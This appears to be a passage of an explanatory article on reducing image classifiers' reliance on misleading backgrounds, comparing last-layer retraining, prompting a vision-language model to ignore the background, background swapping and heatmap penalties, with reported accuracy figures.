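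The new layer had trained on random backgrounds, so its improvement on other random backgrounds isn't surprising. Accuracy also rose in a stricter test that put the objects in front of paintings, which had not appeared behind objects in training. The benefit was small on ImageNet-R, where the objects themselves change style.

Once the computer has stored the representations, retraining the last layer on more than a million pictures takes only minutes. The main difficulty is finding the balanced pictures, which requires knowing the misleading feature in advance. When Roder and Schweighofer left out the mismatched Waterbirds pictures, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.1%.

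Retraining only the last layer also limits a network to the features that its earlier layers provide. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, the share of its decisions that followed shape when shape and texture conflicted rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the same pictures gave 81.4%. A new last layer also can't undo feature contamination, in which a single neuron responds to both relevant and irrelevant features.

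### Asking a general model to ignore the background

If a model accepts written instructions, a user can try to correct it without training it. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and pictures, to classify the bird in each Waterbirds picture as a landbird or a waterbird and to ignore the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%, and it did significantly worse without the instruction.

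For comparison, a version of CLIP scored 31.5%, but it received only the class names and no instruction. Backgrounds are only part of the reason for its low score, because "landbird" is an unusual word and the model may not associate it with the right species. On the hard level of many-to-many Spawrious, where the labels are familiar dog breeds, CLIP reached 79.9%, compared with 64.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with swapped backgrounds.

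The instruction needs no new pictures or labels, but the user has to know that the background is misleading, and running such a large model takes more computation than running an ordinary classifier. Even with the instruction, the model got nearly three in ten pictures wrong in its worst group, so telling a model to ignore a feature doesn't reliably remove that feature's influence.

### Would these remedies help with uncorrelated backgrounds?

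Background swapping should help when a network fits accidental details of a limited training set. In the linear example with 100 railway photographs, greenery received a weight only because it happened to correlate with the errors in the ratings. If we paste every person onto all 100 backgrounds and keep each person's rating, every background appears with the same 100 ratings. This removes the accidental correlation, so the best-fitting weight for greenery is zero.

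Swapping backgrounds between training photographs wouldn't prevent the feature contamination that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which the network learns whatever is typical of all its backgrounds. If every photograph comes from the same gravel yard, every picture still has gravel after the swap. Researchers would need to add backgrounds from other places, which means anticipating where the classifier might be used.

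Setpal and Liu's loss seems better suited to this problem, since it penalizes any background contribution, correlated or not. But it can detect only contributions that appear in the background patches near the end of the network and favour one label over another. In a patch on the person, a contaminated neuron could respond to both the person and the gravel, and the loss would count its whole output as evidence from the object.

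The case for large learning rates is weaker here, because their proposed mechanism depends on the spurious feature matching the label in most pictures but not in a minority. A background that is uncorrelated with the label doesn't create this split. Last-layer retraining can reduce the weight on a separate background feature, but it requires pictures that show the feature is unhelpful. Held-out pictures with the same backgrounds as the training set may not show this.

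Adachi and Yamaguchi tested their penalty on uncorrelated backgrounds. They placed textured digits on textured backgrounds and varied how often they chose the background at random instead of based on the digit. The test pictures always had random backgrounds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Random backgrounds in training | Ordinary training | With the heatmap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.3 | 46.7 |
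| 20% | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 60% | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| 100% | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The penalty helped only when the background matched the digit every time. In the last row, where the backgrounds are uncorrelated with the digits, ordinary training already left almost no errors to correct. The digits also nearly filled the picture, and the test backgrounds used the same kinds of texture as the training backgrounds, so the context had hardly changed.

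Results on photographs of cats and dogs are similarly inconclusive. Training with outlines for all the pictures gave 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training, although the heatmaps focused more clearly on the animals. The test pictures again came from the same collection as the training pictures.

The researchers also tried smaller digits, which made the task harder, but only with backgrounds that matched the label throughout training. When the digits were about half the picture's width, the penalty raised accuracy from 18.7% to 22.6%. Both methods were at chance when the digits were an eighth of the width. A useful test for extra features would be to train a network on small digits with random backgrounds, then switch to background textures it had never seen. A network trained without the penalty would probably make enough errors on those textures to show whether the penalty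 helps.
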